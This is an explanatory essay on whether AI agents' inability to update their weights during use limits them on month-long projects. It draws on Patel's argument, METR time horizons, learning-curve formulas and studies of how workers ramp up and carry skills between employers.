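# On-the-job learning and whether its absence limits AI agents on multi-week tasks

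## The argument that agents need to learn on the job

On-the-job learning is the improvement people get from doing a piece of work, as opposed to studying for it beforehand. A programmer who joins a company finds out which parts of the code break easily, gets faster with the team's tools and learns how the manager likes reports to be written. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, do nearly all their learning in training, before anyone uses them, and don't change with use. Companies now give these models whole projects as well as single questions, and researchers and commentators disagree about how much the lack of on-the-job learning will matter. Some expect it to keep AI systems from finishing projects that take weeks or months, even if those systems do well on day-long projects. Others think good notes and a long working memory will work just as well.

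### What an agent consists of

A language model is a neural network, a program that turns input text into output text using a huge number of simple, connected units. Each connection has a numerical *weight* that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start random, and training adjusts them little by little until the outputs are useful. After training, the weights determine how the model responds to any input.

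A model's *context window* is the text it can take into account at one time, measured in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens. Two million tokens is about 25 novels, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explanatory article from the AI news site Transformer. Text in the window can improve a model's work without changing its weights. For example, a model shown a few samples of a house style will write its next paragraph more like them. This *in-context learning* lasts only as long as the text stays in the window.

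An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a web search or file edit, reads the result and acts again until the task is done. The *harness* is the software around the model that builds its context, runs its tool calls and stores its files and notes. When the working history outgrows the model's context window, the harness can replace it with a shorter summary, which is called *compaction*. A *handoff* passes a project from one session to the next through files, notes or summaries. Many harnesses also have a *memory tool*, a store outside the model that the agent can read and update across sessions. A chatbot that seems to remember a user from last week is reading from such a store.

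Developers could let a model's weights change in response to use, which is called *weight updating*, but mostly they don't. One reason is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network tends to lose earlier abilities when it trains on new material. Researchers described the problem in 1989, and large models still have it. Transformer also points out that if every user's feedback altered the model, hostile users could make it racist, and well-meaning ones would probably weaken the effects of its original training. Safety tests would be less reliable too, because a model that keeps changing is no longer the one that passed them. Another reason is cost. A provider saves money by running many users' requests together through one set of weights, and the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that giving each user separate weights would prevent this.

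*Continual learning* is the wider term, covering any improvement carried from earlier work to later work, whether through context, memory or weight updating. Some writers use it only for weight updating, so people discussing it often misunderstand one another. It is roughly true that current models cannot learn continually by updating their weights, but they can do so through context or memory.

### The premises

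The case that agents need to learn on the job comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Long projects require things that nobody can know at the start.
2. People acquire those things while they work.
3. A model with frozen weights keeps only what fits in its context window or its notes.
4. Context and notes are poor substitutes for what people acquire.
5. So agents that can do day-long tasks will stall on month-long ones.

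*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of premise 1. It tests agents on sequences of linked work assignments, one of which follows a chip team that uses an old version of an open-source processor core. The first assignment is to find which bug fixes from newer versions matter to the team's chip, and one of those fixes needs a signal that the old core lacks. Two assignments later, the team decides to keep the old core and patch it, and whoever writes the patch has to know about the missing signal. A briefing on day one could not have mentioned the signal, because the team had not yet examined the fixes.

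"Day-long" in the conclusion means a day of human work. The usual measure is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR mostly pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. METR then fits a logistic curve to an agent's chance of success against those times. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in one hour, because the horizon describes the task's difficulty rather than the agent's speed. The people METR pays are skilled but do not know the project, so their completion times form a *low-context baseline*.

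METR also restricts what counts as a long task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Long tasks by this definition involve some learning, so the argument depends on how much they require.

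### Patel's version

The best-known statement of the argument is a June essay by Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. Patel had probably spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce the podcast. The models tidied transcripts, picked clips to post and helped write essays, all at about five out of ten. It bothered him that they didn't improve. His human editors had become extremely good without anyone needing to design a training course for each part of their job. They noticed small things, thought about what the audience responded to and changed how they worked.

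To show why written instructions fall short, Patel imagines saxophone lessons in which each student gets only one try. At the student's first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next beginner reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. The notes improve with each student, but nobody learns to play. Patel thinks anyone teaching a language model has to use this method.

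Patel acknowledges that models learn within a session. When he co-writes an essay with one, its early suggestions are bad, but they can become good after he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it the result. The model loses this feel for his style when the session ends. Compacting a session into a summary also loses information. The coding agent Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that he and it had worked hard for, because the summary left out the reason for it.

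The saxophone analogy works best for skills that are hard to put into words, such as breath and fingering. It fits office work less well, because a model that reads notes on a codebase can already program, much as a trained saxophonist can already play when reading how a particular band performs its set. Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. The teacher in the story could send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as he liked, with hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions and the freedom to build new tools. For the essay problem, Mowshowitz would start each session with chosen examples of Patel's style. For the lost optimisation, he would put the reason in a code comment so that the agent would read it before deleting anything, though he admitted he did not know whether that worked yet. He also thinks the comparison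 with employees ignores their cost, since many are unprofitable for years and hardly anyone has invested that much in one AI tool.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observed that AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this effort would be wasted if models were about to learn on the job, so the spending suggests that the companies don't expect that soon. His example comes from a dinner with a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the dinner replied that image classification is easy to train for. Patel's answer is that nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next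 small task in the same laboratory.

This is weak evidence of what the companies believe. Employers prefer applicants who already know Excel, even though they believe people can learn it. Patel himself accepts that it makes sense to train models to use common tools once, for everybody. The essay's macrophage example is stronger because it concerns skills so specific to one workplace that no shared training run will include them.

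The strongest reply to all this is that a record of a worker's first months might fit in a model's context window. Patel responds to it in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). His objection is partly about memory. Llama 3 70B builds up 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token it reads, about 35 million times what training stores per token in the weights. He adds that people compress their working lives into intuitions instead of keeping a transcript, and that the compression helps them generalise. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, a million tokens cover at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. At that rate, six months of full-time work would take about two billion tokens. Text is far more compact than screenshots, so a programmer's record would be a good deal shorter.

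### Context, skill and preferences

Patel's examples mix three things a worker learns, which call for different remedies. The reason behind an optimisation is *acquired context*, a fact about one project, codebase, organisation or client that a worker picks up by working there. Saxophone playing is *acquired skill*, an ability that improves with practice and that the worker can take to another job. The feel for Patel's prose is knowledge of someone's preferences. Like context, it is specific to one setting, but that person often cannot state the preferences in full. A newcomer has to gain all three, which takes up much of the *ramp-up time*, the time needed to match an established worker's output.

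Zhao and colleagues divide knowledge that carries over between assignments more finely, into five kinds. Two of them, tool use and strategy, are mostly skill. Earlier data and files are context, and the professional rules and conventions that an agent picks up are mostly context too. They call preferences "user context." Some cases, such as the macrophage example, fall between categories. Telling the cells apart is a skill, but part of it is of little use outside that laboratory.

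The distinction matters because notes preserve some things better than others. One sentence can record the reason for an optimisation, but a preference may need a dozen examples, and no one learns to play the saxophone just by reading a page of notes. Premise 4 could therefore be right about skill and wrong about context. In that case, an agent would do badly on month-long projects that require learning new skills and well on those that only require remembering context.

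### One rule for every substitute

Zhao and colleagues also supply a formula general enough to hold every way an agent might learn from its work:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights and s is the stored state, which is whatever the learner retains outside the weights. An agent's stored state includes things like memories and saved procedures. The experience e is the material available to learn from, such as tool calls, their results and any feedback. The update U takes the old weights, old state and new experience, and produces new weights and a new state. The subscript n counts updates, and one update may draw on many actions.

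With frozen weights, the rule reduces to Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). Suppose an agent discovers that a project's tests fail unless a certain database is running. The failed run and the repair make up eₙ. The agent's substitutes for human learning are keeping the lesson in the context window, saving it in a summary or note, or adding it to the weights through further training.

| Substitute | Weights (θ) | Stored state (s) |
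|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Unchanged | Changes if the harness carries the text into later contexts |
| Compaction | Unchanged | A summary replaces the full history |
| Handoff | Unchanged | Files and notes pass to a new session |
| Memory tool, written lessons, saved procedures | Unchanged | The agent adds or revises entries |
| Weight updating | Change | May hold old examples for retraining |
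| Test-time training (optimising on inputs that arrive during use) | Change in some designs | Changes in designs with a separate adaptive memory |

Most rows leave θ unchanged but still count as continual learning in the wide sense. Patel and his critics disagree about whether changes to s can substitute for changes to θ, given that the same unchanged model has to read s every time. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* conjectures that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, whereas new weights could form concepts it lacks. That would be a reason to doubt that changes to s are enough. The formula can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't measure the quality of the changes, so a harness that fills a file with useless notes also satisfies it.

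### What each premise rests on

Premise 3 is the closest to plain fact because it describes how current products work. It has exceptions. Patel cites Cursor Tab, a code-completion model that keeps learning after release from more than 400 million requests a day. But it learns only which suggested edits programmers accept, with the same result for all users, and one client's project has far too little data for that kind of training. A company could make premise 3 false with its next release, and product documentation would be enough to show it.

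Hardly anyone disputes premise 2. The open questions are how fast people learn and how much of what they learn is context rather than skill. Evidence would come from output records of new employees and from trials that give insiders and outsiders the same task.

Premise 1 is also factual in its general form. METR says that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with existing code. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two reinforcement-learning researchers go further. They propose what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep revising its picture of it. Still, "cannot know at the start" covers two situations. Some facts are already in documents on the first day, and a newcomer has no time to read them but an agent could do so in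 minutes. Others, like the missing signal in the processor core, are discovered only by doing the work. An experiment could separate the two by giving an agent every existing record at the start and measuring how much of its shortfall remains.

The main dispute is over premise 4. Its most direct test is the *gain*, an agent's score with its accumulated experience minus its score without it. Zhao and colleagues describe a suitable control, which resets the harness to its initial knowledge before each task and holds the model, tasks, feedback and budget fixed. A gain near zero would support premise 4, while a gain close to what people achieve over the same work would be strong evidence against it. Even a low gain might not last. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to write and read their own notes by scoring them on later tasks where they can use the notes, with a penalty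 for length. If that works, poor notes are a fault of current training and only weak evidence about what notes can achieve.

The four premises alone do not establish the conclusion. An agent with poor substitutes for on-the-job learning might still finish a month-long project by relearning things as it goes, since agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The argument also requires that a lack of learning be what holds agents back, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply to Patel, doubted that this was true for most useful tasks. If the argument is right, agents should fail more often on projects that depend on accumulated knowledge than on equally long projects that don't. METR's time horizons cannot yet show such a pattern, because the tasks are self-contained by design and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current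 task set.

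## How fast people improve at a new job

How much an agent loses by not learning during a four-week project depends partly on how much a person would learn in that time. For about a century, psychologists have timed people repeating small tasks, and economists have output records from factories and repair firms. There is less evidence on office workers, and most of it concerns programmers, whose output is hard to count.

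### The shape of a learning curve

People speed up quickly when they start repeating a task, then more and more slowly. The *power law of practice* puts this into a formula:

Tₙ = T₁ × n⁻ᵇ

T₁ is the time the first attempt takes, Tₙ is the time the nth takes, and b sets how steeply the times fall. Doubling the number of attempts multiplies the time by 2⁻ᵇ. If each doubling cuts the time by 20%, then 2⁻ᵇ = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. The 16th attempt comes after four doublings, so it takes 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the original time. Someone who needed an hour at first now needs about 25 minutes. Another 16 attempts shorten the task by only about five more minutes.

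*Wright's law* applies the same idea to industry. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. But a factory's costs also fall because of better tools, redesigned parts and smoother scheduling, so the law is a poor guide to how long one employee keeps learning. The economist Andrew Weiss studied newly hired production workers and found that they improved greatly in their first few months but not noticeably after six. He concluded that their learning did not cause the savings that came with cumulative output.

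Averages can mislead in the laboratory too. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000), in *The Power Law Repealed*, found that an exponential curve fits individual learners better than a power law does:

Tₙ = A + B × e⁻ᶜ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾

Here A is the best time the person will ever reach, B is how far above A they start, and c is the learning rate. Each repetition removes the same fraction of the time still above A.

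Averaging can hide this. Suppose two people start equally far above their best times, and one halves the excess every 5 repetitions while the other halves it every 50. Their average excess halves in the first 13 repetitions but takes another 37 to halve again. The average suggests that learning keeps slowing, as in a power law, even though each person improves at a constant proportional rate. It slows because the fast learner soon has little left to gain.

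Both formulas also assume that the biggest improvements come at the very start. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) point out clear exceptions in *Refining the Law of Practice*. They tested a delayed exponential, in which progress can be slow before the usual curve sets in, and their results favoured it in a clear majority of the experimental tasks. A slow start seems plausible for jobs too, since a newcomer may spend days working out what the task is. The choice of formula matters most for long forecasts, because an exponential learner gets close to a limit after a fairly definite amount of practice, whereas the simple power law has no limit above zero.

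### Output records

Data on windshield installers are unusually clean because installers mostly work alone and the company can count what each one finishes. *Tenure and output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2008) used an autoglass company's records of output and pay. An installer's output was 53% higher after eight months than at the start. Pay rose far less steeply over the first year and a half, so earlier research that estimated learning from wage growth would have missed much of this improvement.

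People who stayed longer at the company had higher output and learned faster early on. A simple comparison of veterans with recruits would therefore overstate how much people learn on the job, because part of the gap exists only because less productive workers left sooner.

Improvement at programming is harder to measure. In *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues tracked newcomers in eight Microsoft product groups, which together had several thousand developers. They defined ramp-up time as the time a newcomer took to reach the median output of existing employees, and measured output by check-ins (changes submitted to the shared code), lines changed and files changed. Newcomers reached the median for check-ins first, then lines, then files.

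Rastogi and colleagues give each duration as a percentage of the longest because Microsoft kept the actual times confidential. Median ramp-up took 32–45% of that maximum for check-ins, depending on the product group, and 68–100% for files. Ramp-up therefore took roughly twice as long for files as for check-ins. Rastogi and colleagues suggest this is because changing several files requires a broader understanding of the task. In a 2017 version of the study, they describe ramp-ups of several weeks as common.

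Experienced recruits did not catch up any sooner. Measured by files changed, middle-level and senior hires took about 22% longer than entry-level ones. Senior people probably spend more time on design and meetings, which check-ins do not record, so this hardly shows that experience is useless. But it fits the idea that everyone has to learn the project itself, whatever they could do before.

Some of the delay had causes other than learning. Rastogi and colleagues also surveyed 411 developers who had been at Microsoft for 6 to 13 months. Respondents described waiting for access permissions, configuring their machines and, in some cases, settling in a new country. About two-thirds of those who answered a question on documentation said poor documentation delayed their first check-in. An agent that starts with working tools and permissions avoids some of these delays, so human ramp-up times overstate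 how much human learning it has to replace.

Zhou and Mockus (2010) found in *Developer Fluency* that the number of tasks a developer completed each month levelled off within a few months in three small and medium-sized software projects, and took up to a year to do so in a large one. Newcomers soon completed as many tasks as their colleagues, but they started with easier ones. When Zhou and Mockus adjusted for task difficulty, productivity kept rising throughout the three years they measured.

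In *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, Begel and Simon watched eight recent graduates at Microsoft for a total of 85 hours during their first six months. The graduates could already program and write design specifications. In a related two-month study, *Novice Software Developers, All Over Again* (2008), Begel and Simon explained many of the newcomers' behaviours as socialisation, the process of becoming a working member of an organisation. Neither study measured how long newcomers took to catch up. In their chapter in *Making Software* (2010), edited by Oram and Wilson, they recommend intensive mentoring in the first month, which suggests that they thought help was most valuable then.

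### Employers' estimates

Managers' estimates of ramp-up time are easy to confuse with figures based on output records. A company that reports a three-month ramp-up may have measured output or asked a few team leaders for their impressions.

Managers seem to get the general direction right. *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience* uses a survey of firms that asks managers about individual workers' productivity and separates time in the current job from total work experience. Early in a job, productivity grew faster than wages, which Shaw and Lazear also found from output records. This agreement makes the managers' comparisons more credible, but it does not test their estimates of how many weeks a newcomer needs.

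When managers say how long onboarding takes, they often mean the time until a new engineer first delivers something. Swimm, a startup that surveyed more than 80 people about onboarding, reports in a HackerNoon article that most team leaders first give this figure, then agree that onboarding continues after that point. The survey is weak evidence because Swimm has a commercial interest in the subject, but the Microsoft data show why the distinction matters. In most of the product groups, the time to a newcomer's first check-in had little correlation with how much longer the newcomer took to ramp up. An engineer who ships a small fix in the first week may still need months to match the rest of the team.

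### Brooks's law

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because newcomers need time to become productive. Experienced colleagues also have to stop work to teach them, and a larger team has more people to coordinate. According to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, Brooks called the rule an "outrageous oversimplification".

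In a simple model, whether Brooks's law holds depends on how ramp-up time compares with the time left on the project. Suppose five programmers have four weeks of work left, or 20 person-weeks, and a manager adds two people. During ramp-up, each newcomer produces nothing and takes up half of one veteran's time, so the team does four person-weeks of work per week instead of five. Once the newcomers are fully productive, it does seven. The project finishes later than it would have without them if ramp-up takes more than about 2.7 weeks. With 16 weeks of work left, the limit is nearly 11 weeks. Time spent on coordination would lower both limits.

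Brooks's law is hard to test with real projects. In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues analysed 201 GitHub projects with more than 100,000 developers in total. They deliberately sampled both small and large teams, because a random sample would have contained mostly small ones. Output per person fell as teams grew, and changes in how people collaborated could explain the fall. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) re-examines the study and summarises the original conclusion as support for Brooks's law.

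That conclusion goes beyond the data. A team of 50 may produce less per person than a team of 5 because it needs more coordination, even if nobody has joined either for years. Gote and colleagues also measured output over 42-week windows, which would hide most of a newcomer's slow first month. Their result is better evidence about the effects of coordination than about how fast newcomers learn.

Data from commercial projects are no more decisive. *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law*, from the software estimation firm QSM, found that large projects with big teams did not take notably longer than average, although they cost more and had lower quality. On small projects, bigger teams shortened the schedule somewhat, but this benefit disappeared at around 100,000 lines of code. A 2019 article in Communications of the ACM is more critical of the law and calls an earlier critique by the software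 writer Steve McConnell a "definitive refutation". Brooks was probably right that new people take up a team's time before they save any, but his law is a poor guide to how long that lasts.

### What four weeks can contain

A four-week project has about 20 working days. The power law gives a rough estimate of how much faster a complete beginner could get at the project's tasks in that time. The table uses the earlier value of b, 0.32.

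| How often the task comes up | Repetitions in four weeks | Time for the last attempt, compared with the first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten times a day | 200 | 18% |
| Once a day | 20 | 38% |
| Once a week | 4 | 64% |
| Once in the project | 1 | 100% |

Real work is less repetitive than this, and speed is only one kind of improvement. But the table shows why a newcomer can become quick with a team's test commands within days and still be a beginner at its monthly release.

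Most people hired for such a project are not complete beginners. Under the same formula, someone who has performed a task 1,000 times would get only about 6% faster from another 200 repetitions. Four weeks is too short to change a professional's well-practised skills much, so most of the quick improvement would have to come from learning things that are new to that person, such as an unfamiliar tool or the layout of the code.

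Improvements that take months mostly come after a multi-week project has ended. The windshield data give a rough idea of the scale, though the 53% gain over eight months doesn't show how much came in the first month. If output rose in a straight line, an installer would be about 7% more productive at the end of month one. If the gap to full productivity halved every two months, the figure would be about 17%. Average output over the month would be only 3% to 9% above the starting level, because the improvement is gradual. An installer who learned nothing during that month would therefore lose less than a tenth of the month's output.

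Improvements that take years, such as the ability to handle a project's hardest tasks, barely begin in four weeks. People often finish a month-long project in an unfamiliar codebase before they have fully ramped up. This weakens the argument that agents will stall on month-long projects because they don't improve on the job as people do. The argument is stronger for a six-month project, which would include much of the ramp-up that Zhou and Mockus measured.

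Windshield installation may make learning look less important than it is on a project whose tasks depend on each other. An installer who learns nothing from Monday's car can still fit the glass on Tuesday's. In the chip project described earlier, the patch could fail if no one knows about the missing signal, even though discovering that it's missing might take only an afternoon and barely affect average output.

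## Knowledge of the project versus skill at the work

A note can record the chip's missing signal, but it cannot pass on the skill of finding such faults. How much agents lose by not learning on the job therefore depends on how much of a worker's improvement comes from skill rather than knowledge of the project.

The best evidence comes from people who move between workplaces, because they keep their skill but lose most of their context. They resemble an agent that can already do the work but is new to the project.

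### Human capital

Economists use *human capital* to mean the knowledge and abilities that make people productive. In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) divided on-the-job training by where it is useful. *General* training raises a worker's productivity in many firms. A doctor who trains at one hospital, for example, can use the same skills at others. *Specific* training raises productivity more in the firm that provides it than in others, and Becker counted getting to know an organisation as specific training. He thought much training was a mixture of the two.

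His theory also implies that wages are a poor measure of how much context a worker has acquired. General training makes workers more valuable to other employers, so competition pushes up their pay, but completely specific training doesn't affect what other firms would offer. Someone who knows a company's systems thoroughly may therefore be far more productive there without earning much more.

Gibbons and Waldman (2003), in *Enriching a Theory of Wage and Promotion Dynamics Inside Firms*, added the concept of *task-specific* human capital, which is tied to the tasks a person performs rather than to the firm. A programmer who becomes a manager at the same company still knows the company but has less use for years of debugging practice.

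Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, measured how well such skills transfer. They combined the job histories of more than 100,000 German workers from 1975 to 2001 with surveys of what people do in each occupation. In a simplified version of their model, every occupation mixes analytical and manual tasks, and β is the weight on the analytical ones. A worker who moves from occupation 1 to occupation 2 keeps this share of their task-specific skill:

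share kept = 1 − |β₁ − β₂|

A worker who moves from an occupation with β = 0.75 to one with β = 0.5 keeps 75% of their task-specific skill. Likewise, a carpenter keeps more of it by becoming a cabinet maker than a baker. Gathmann and Schönberg calculated that workers who lost their jobs and found similar occupations lost 12% of their wages, while those who had to move to very different ones lost almost three times as much. They attributed at least 40% of university graduates' wage growth over ten years to task-specific skill.

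These results suggest that much of what people learn at work is useful elsewhere. But they are based on wages, so by Becker's argument they probably understate how much people learn about a particular firm.

### Tacit knowledge

We can know where a piece of knowledge is useful without knowing whether anyone can write it down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word *tacit* for knowledge that people have but can't put into words. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he points out that people can ride a bicycle with no idea, or a completely wrong one, of how they keep their balance. They rely on many small movements while attending to the ride as a whole, and concentrating on the movements disrupts the ride.

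Polanyi argues that intellectual work has the same structure. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but this knowledge is useless until the student learns to recognise them in patients. Specialists who classify insects also need years of practice.

Polanyi accepted that people can make some tacit knowledge explicit. Motion studies, which break a physical skill into its movements, can help with training. But a learner still has to discover how to coordinate the movements, and any instruction relies on the learner's intelligence to fill in what the teacher left out.

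This last point partly favors agents that can already program, because they can fill in much of what a note leaves out. For example, a programmer who reads "The refund job isn't idempotent" knows that running the job twice could pay a customer twice, while most people wouldn't understand the note.

Both context and skill vary in how easily they can be written down. A checklist for upgrading a database records a skill that is useful in many companies, but the local knowledge in Patel's macrophage example may be very hard to put into words.

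### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Many heart surgeons in Pennsylvania operate at more than one hospital during the same few months. Comparing a surgeon's results across those hospitals avoids a problem with studies of people who change jobs, which is that those people also gain experience as time passes. *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) used records of more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations from 1994 and 1995, covering 203 surgeons and 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital.

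Huckman and Pisano tested whether a patient's chance of dying in hospital, adjusted for the patient's condition, depended on how many bypass operations the surgeon had performed in the previous quarter. They counted operations at the same hospital separately from those elsewhere. If experience were fully portable, an operation at either place would help equally.

An increase of one standard deviation in cases at the same hospital, about 18 a quarter, was associated with a 0.34 percentage point drop in mortality, or 18.9% of the average predicted risk. An increase of one standard deviation in cases at other hospitals, about 10 a quarter, was associated with a drop of 0.01 points, which was not statistically significant.

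Those increases differ in size, so the effect per case is a fairer comparison. Each extra case at the same hospital was associated with about 1.1% lower odds of death, compared with 0.07% for each extra case elsewhere. The estimate for cases elsewhere is imprecise, and its margin of error almost reaches the same-hospital figure, but the difference between the two was significant at the 3% level.

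The result held when Huckman and Pisano gave each hospital its own baseline to check whether surgeons simply did more of their work at better hospitals. Surgeons' influence may explain some of the difference between same-hospital and other cases, since bypass surgery brings in a lot of money and a hospital might give its busiest surgeons the best nurses and anaesthetists. When Huckman and Pisano controlled for a surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations, the benefit of same-hospital cases shrank by about a fifth but remained significant. However, the difference between same-hospital and other cases was then significant only at the 13% level. The published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), describes the evidence for familiarity as preliminary.

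They also could not separate learning from fit. A surgeon might work well with one hospital's staff from the first day and therefore take more cases there. The surgeon would then perform better at that hospital without having learned anything there.

This is consistent with Becker's view of doctors. Surgeons train for up to 11 years and can use nearly everything they learn at their next hospital. The study concerns a smaller advantage on top of that training. Notes could cover some of it, such as where a hospital keeps its equipment. But surgical teams whose members know each other well often work with very little talk, and a new surgeon can't learn that from a manual. A coding agent that works alone needs less of this coordination.

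### Analysts who change employers

Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) found in *Can They Take It With Them?* that star security analysts who changed employers got worse immediately and performed below their earlier level for at least five years. Security analysts study companies and advise investors, which is work they could seemingly do equally well anywhere. An earlier version with the same title, by Groysberg and Nanda (2004), used records of analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996.

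The decline was largest for analysts who joined weaker firms or moved without colleagues. Those who moved between equally capable firms did worse for two years. Analysts who joined better firms or brought team members along showed no significant decline.

Part of the fall might have happened anyway, because banks probably like to hire analysts after an exceptionally good year, and such years tend not to repeat. That doesn't easily explain why analysts who moved with colleagues avoided the fall, although analysts who can bring a team may be stronger to begin with. Analysts at weaker firms may also have suffered from poor support rather than from losing what they knew.

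Moves between equal firms are the most informative because the analysts' resources should have been similar. The decline lasted two years, much longer than anyone needs to read a new employer's documents. If lost context caused the decline, much of that context was probably in working relationships and habits that are hard to write down. This is a bad sign for agents in jobs that depend on colleagues, but it matters less for a project whose important facts are mostly in files.

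### Programmers who change systems

*Learning from Experience in Software Development* (Boh, Slaughter and Espinosa, 2007) studied work closer to what agents do now. It analysed more than 14 years of changes to a large telecommunications product, from the start of its development, and compared the value of experience with the same system, related systems and unrelated ones.

Individual developers' productivity rose most with experience on the system they were changing. Experience with related systems mattered more for groups and whole units, perhaps because their changes more often crossed from one system into another. Experience with unrelated systems helped least in every case. If these developers had mainly gained general programming skill, experience with unrelated systems should have helped nearly as much as experience with the one they were changing.

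Even experience on a single system combines knowledge of the project with skill at the work. A developer who keeps changing one system learns its layout, but also practises the same sort of change in the same language. Managers might also give the hardest changes to the developers who know a system best, which would make those developers' advantage look smaller than it is.

Kang and Hahn (2009), in *Learning and Forgetting Curves in Software Development*, used project records from an IT services company to compare experience with the client's line of business, the technology and the development method. Experience with the same method or technology improved projects more than experience in the same line of business.

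Kang and Hahn's explanation is that methods are mostly know-how, which people gain through practice, while facts about a business are know-what, which they can also learn from teaching. This fits the idea that documents can replace some experience. But two banks can have very different software, so experience with another bank is a poor measure of how well someone knows the current project. Kang and Hahn also found that people forgot methods more easily than technologies or business facts. An agent with frozen weights has an advantage here because it doesn't forget methods between projects.

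### What a client will accept

Knowledge of customers' preferences can stay useful when a worker changes workplaces, because the preferences belong to the customers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* observes that hair stylists who move can take devoted customers with them. These stylists have to learn a new salon but still know how each of those customers likes their hair.

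*Learning Effects of Domain, Technology, and Customer Knowledge in Information Systems Development* (Kang, Hahn and De, 2017) makes a similar distinction for software projects. It treats knowledge of the customer as separate from knowledge of the business or the technology. According to NUS Computing's *Does "practice makes perfect" apply to businesses too?*, the study's data covered nearly 500 projects and more than 2,300 employees over 20 years.

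People learn what others prefer mainly through feedback, and Polanyi's account of recognising faces helps explain why. A witness may struggle to describe a suspect but pick him out of a line-up. Similarly, a manager may recognise a good report without being able to list what makes it good, so the worker has to produce a draft and see how the manager responds.

How fast an agent learns a client's preferences depends on how much each response conveys. If a client only approves or rejects a draft once a week, four weeks of verdicts can distinguish at most 2⁴, or 16, possible sets of preferences. A page of comments or a rewritten paragraph conveys far more. An agent that works ten times faster than a person doesn't get the client's reactions any sooner, so speed helps less with learning preferences than with reading documentation. The agent can still save the reactions it gets.

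### Sorting what a newcomer learns

Suppose a programmer has four weeks to move an online shop to a new payment provider. The table sorts what she might learn by whether she could pass it on in writing. The middle column includes facts that she has to discover during the project, because a colleague could use them once they were written down. The last column describes what a person has to learn by doing. A model may already have some of those skills from training, but it can't have learned this shop's code or this client's taste from training.

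| | Written down already | Could be written down | Learned only by doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Context** | The provider's manual, the database layout and old bug reports | Why the refund code runs twice, and which test fails at random | A feel for which parts of the code tend to break together |
| **Skill** | How to use the programming language and test tools | The steps an experienced colleague follows to trace a lost payment | Tracing an unfamiliar fault quickly |
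| **Preferences** | The client's brief and style guide | Comments on the first draft, with examples of accepted and rejected pages | Predicting the client's reaction to a problem that no earlier comment covers |

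## Human baselines from people new to the project

The programmer with the new payment provider would spend part of her four weeks learning the shop's code, and a colleague who already knew it would finish sooner. METR bases its time horizons on how long a newcomer takes, so a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a week of an established employee's work. The difference depends on how much of the week the newcomer spends learning.

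### From completion times to a horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), using 170 tasks that ranged from one-second choices to a 30-hour project. For most tasks longer than a minute, METR timed contractors with an average of about five years of relevant experience. It paid them bonuses for finishing tasks and for beating other contractors' times.

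The geometric mean that METR uses is the nth root of n times multiplied together. If one contractor takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. The logistic curve for each agent is:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%.

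Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the factor is five, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% chance of finishing an eight-hour task and a 20% chance of finishing a 200-hour one.

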